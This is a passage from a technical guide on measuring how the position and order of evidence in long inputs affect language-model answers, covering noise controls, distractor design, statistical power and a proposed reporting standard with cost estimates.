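A flat curve can hide many individual changes, so a test should also count the questions whose answer depends on order. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) did this for 18 models that accept both images and text in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*. They asked each question with the same material in six different orders and counted the question if any two answers differed. When they reordered retrieved documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer to 8 percent of questions, Claude Opus 4.7 to 11 percent and ChatGPT 5.5 to 26 percent.

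Some of those answers would have changed without any reordering. To estimate how many, Paruchuri and colleagues also ran some questions six times in the same order, using the setting meant to minimise randomness. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 20 percent of its answers when the order of the passages changed and 11 percent when it stayed the same. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 21 and 15 percent. Ordinary variation between runs could therefore account for more than half of the apparent order effect in these cases. The researchers ran this control only on the two Gemini models, so the figures for Claude and ChatGPT have no baseline.

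The share of changed answers also grows with the number of runs. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 95 percent of the time and one other answer 5 percent of the time, whatever the order. Its answers would differ on 9.5 percent of questions across two runs and on 26.5 percent across six. Published shares are therefore comparable only if the tests used the same number of orders. The share of answers that differ between two runs, averaged over pairs of runs, doesn't grow this way.

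### What else to hold fixed or vary

A position curve describes a model under particular conditions. Evaluators should keep some of these conditions fixed within a test and vary the ones that users are likely to vary.

**Distractor difficulty** can change the size of a position effect or create one. The distractors must stay the same while the relevant passage moves, but testing with only one set is not enough to describe the model. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* crosses its four lengths and ten positions with four kinds of distractor (none, weakly similar, highly similar and conflicting) and four kinds of reasoning. It has five random versions of each combination, or 3,200 inputs in total. With 80 inputs for each length and position, the design can show whether similar distractors generally deepen the curve, but five inputs are too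 few to measure performance on a single combination.

Combining factors also multiplies the number of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues used 50 maths problems per condition and compared the middle and end positions for nine models at three lengths. After a strict correction for these 27 comparisons, only six drops were statistically significant. MiMo-v2-Flash's drop from 98 to 74 percent at 32,000 tokens was not one of them. The correction required a result that chance would produce less than once in 2,700 tries. If the same 50 problems appeared in both positions, the strongest possible result from a paired test for this drop would be about once in 2,000. The drop is probably real, but 50 problems were too few to establish it under such a strict threshold.

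As a control, they also left the problem in the middle and added a copy at the end. All nine models then came within 4 points of their normal end-position accuracy at 8,000 tokens, so the surrounding text had not made the problem unsolvable. Two copies in the middle helped less, and one model's accuracy stayed at 4 percent.

Every point on a position curve has to use the same total input length. If the test compares models, the input also has to fill the same share of each model's context window. When the windows differ, a test can't match both the token count and the share across models. Veseli and colleagues matched the share, which suits a study of why the curve changes shape. A lawyer choosing between two models for the same contracts needs the same number of tokens in each. A report that gives both the token count and the share serves either purpose. Veseli and colleagues also avoided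 a common kind of padding that repeats the relevant text, because it would have put the evidence in several places.

**Prompt layout** should match the intended use, and the evaluation should include at least one other layout to test whether the position curve depends on layout. The results of Behera and colleagues suggest that this test should use more than 200 questions.

Zhu and colleagues found that in models that pool their stored context, shifting the text by a few tokens can change accuracy by up to 40 points. An evaluation can keep this **phase** effect out of the position curve for pooling strides of two, four or eight by adding zero to seven tokens before the text, using each number equally often at every position.

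The spacing between relevant pieces of information needs its own series of tests. Tian and colleagues produced 7,040 inputs from a few hand-written examples, so an analysis should treat all versions of one example as a group. More versions show how the effect changes with spacing in those examples, but not whether it holds for others.

### A reporting standard and its cost

Behera and colleagues recommend full position curves, fixed distractors, paired analysis and a check on prompt layout. Paruchuri and colleagues want the share of changed answers reported alongside accuracy, and found no such figure in any of the model cards they examined. Together, their proposals and the noise calculations suggest publishing:

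- the full position curve, with the number of questions and an interval at each place
- accuracy at the worst place, with an interval that allows for having selected it
- the floor and ceiling
- the share of questions whose answer changes between places, and between repeated runs at the same place.

The layout, distractors, input length and context window belong beside these figures. This is what a full version and a cheaper one for routine use might cost in model calls:

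| Part of the test | Full version | Routine version |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passage moved | 800 questions × 10 places = 8,000 | 200 questions × 3 places = 600 |
| Floor | 800 | 200 |
| Ceiling | 800 | 200 |
| One place repeated | 800 | 200 |
| Second prompt layout at three places | 200 × 3 = 600 | – |
| Total | 11,000 | 1,200 |

The ceiling calls are short because they contain only the relevant passage. With the lawyer's 60,000-token contracts, the other calls would use about 612 million input tokens in the full version and 60 million in the routine one.

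At 70 percent accuracy and a correlation of 0.8, the full version would measure a difference between two places to within about 2 points, and the routine version to within about 4. The routine version would almost certainly detect a drop as large as GPT-3.5-Turbo's in 2023, but it would often miss a difference of two or three points. An 80 percent chance of detecting a true 2-point difference would require about 1,650 questions, each tested at both places.

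Some evidence supports using three orders. In a trial on medical questions, Paruchuri and colleagues found that three orders revealed most of the changed answers that six did, with half as many calls. Two calls caught only 47 to 80 percent of them in the text tasks the researchers could assess. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, advises balancing statistical power against budget. It leaves open whether test versions that use less computing power count as good practice.

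Testing only three fixed places could also miss a weak spot between them, such as page 68 on the invented contract curve. The routine version can reduce this risk without adding test runs by keeping the start and end fixed and dividing the third placement among the eight inner places, with 25 questions at each. Twenty-five questions per place are too few to draw the curve, but the 200 inner results together still give a paired comparison with the start and end. The full version is worth running if the inner results are clearly lower, or if the model will soon be used on contracts where one missed clause would be expensive.
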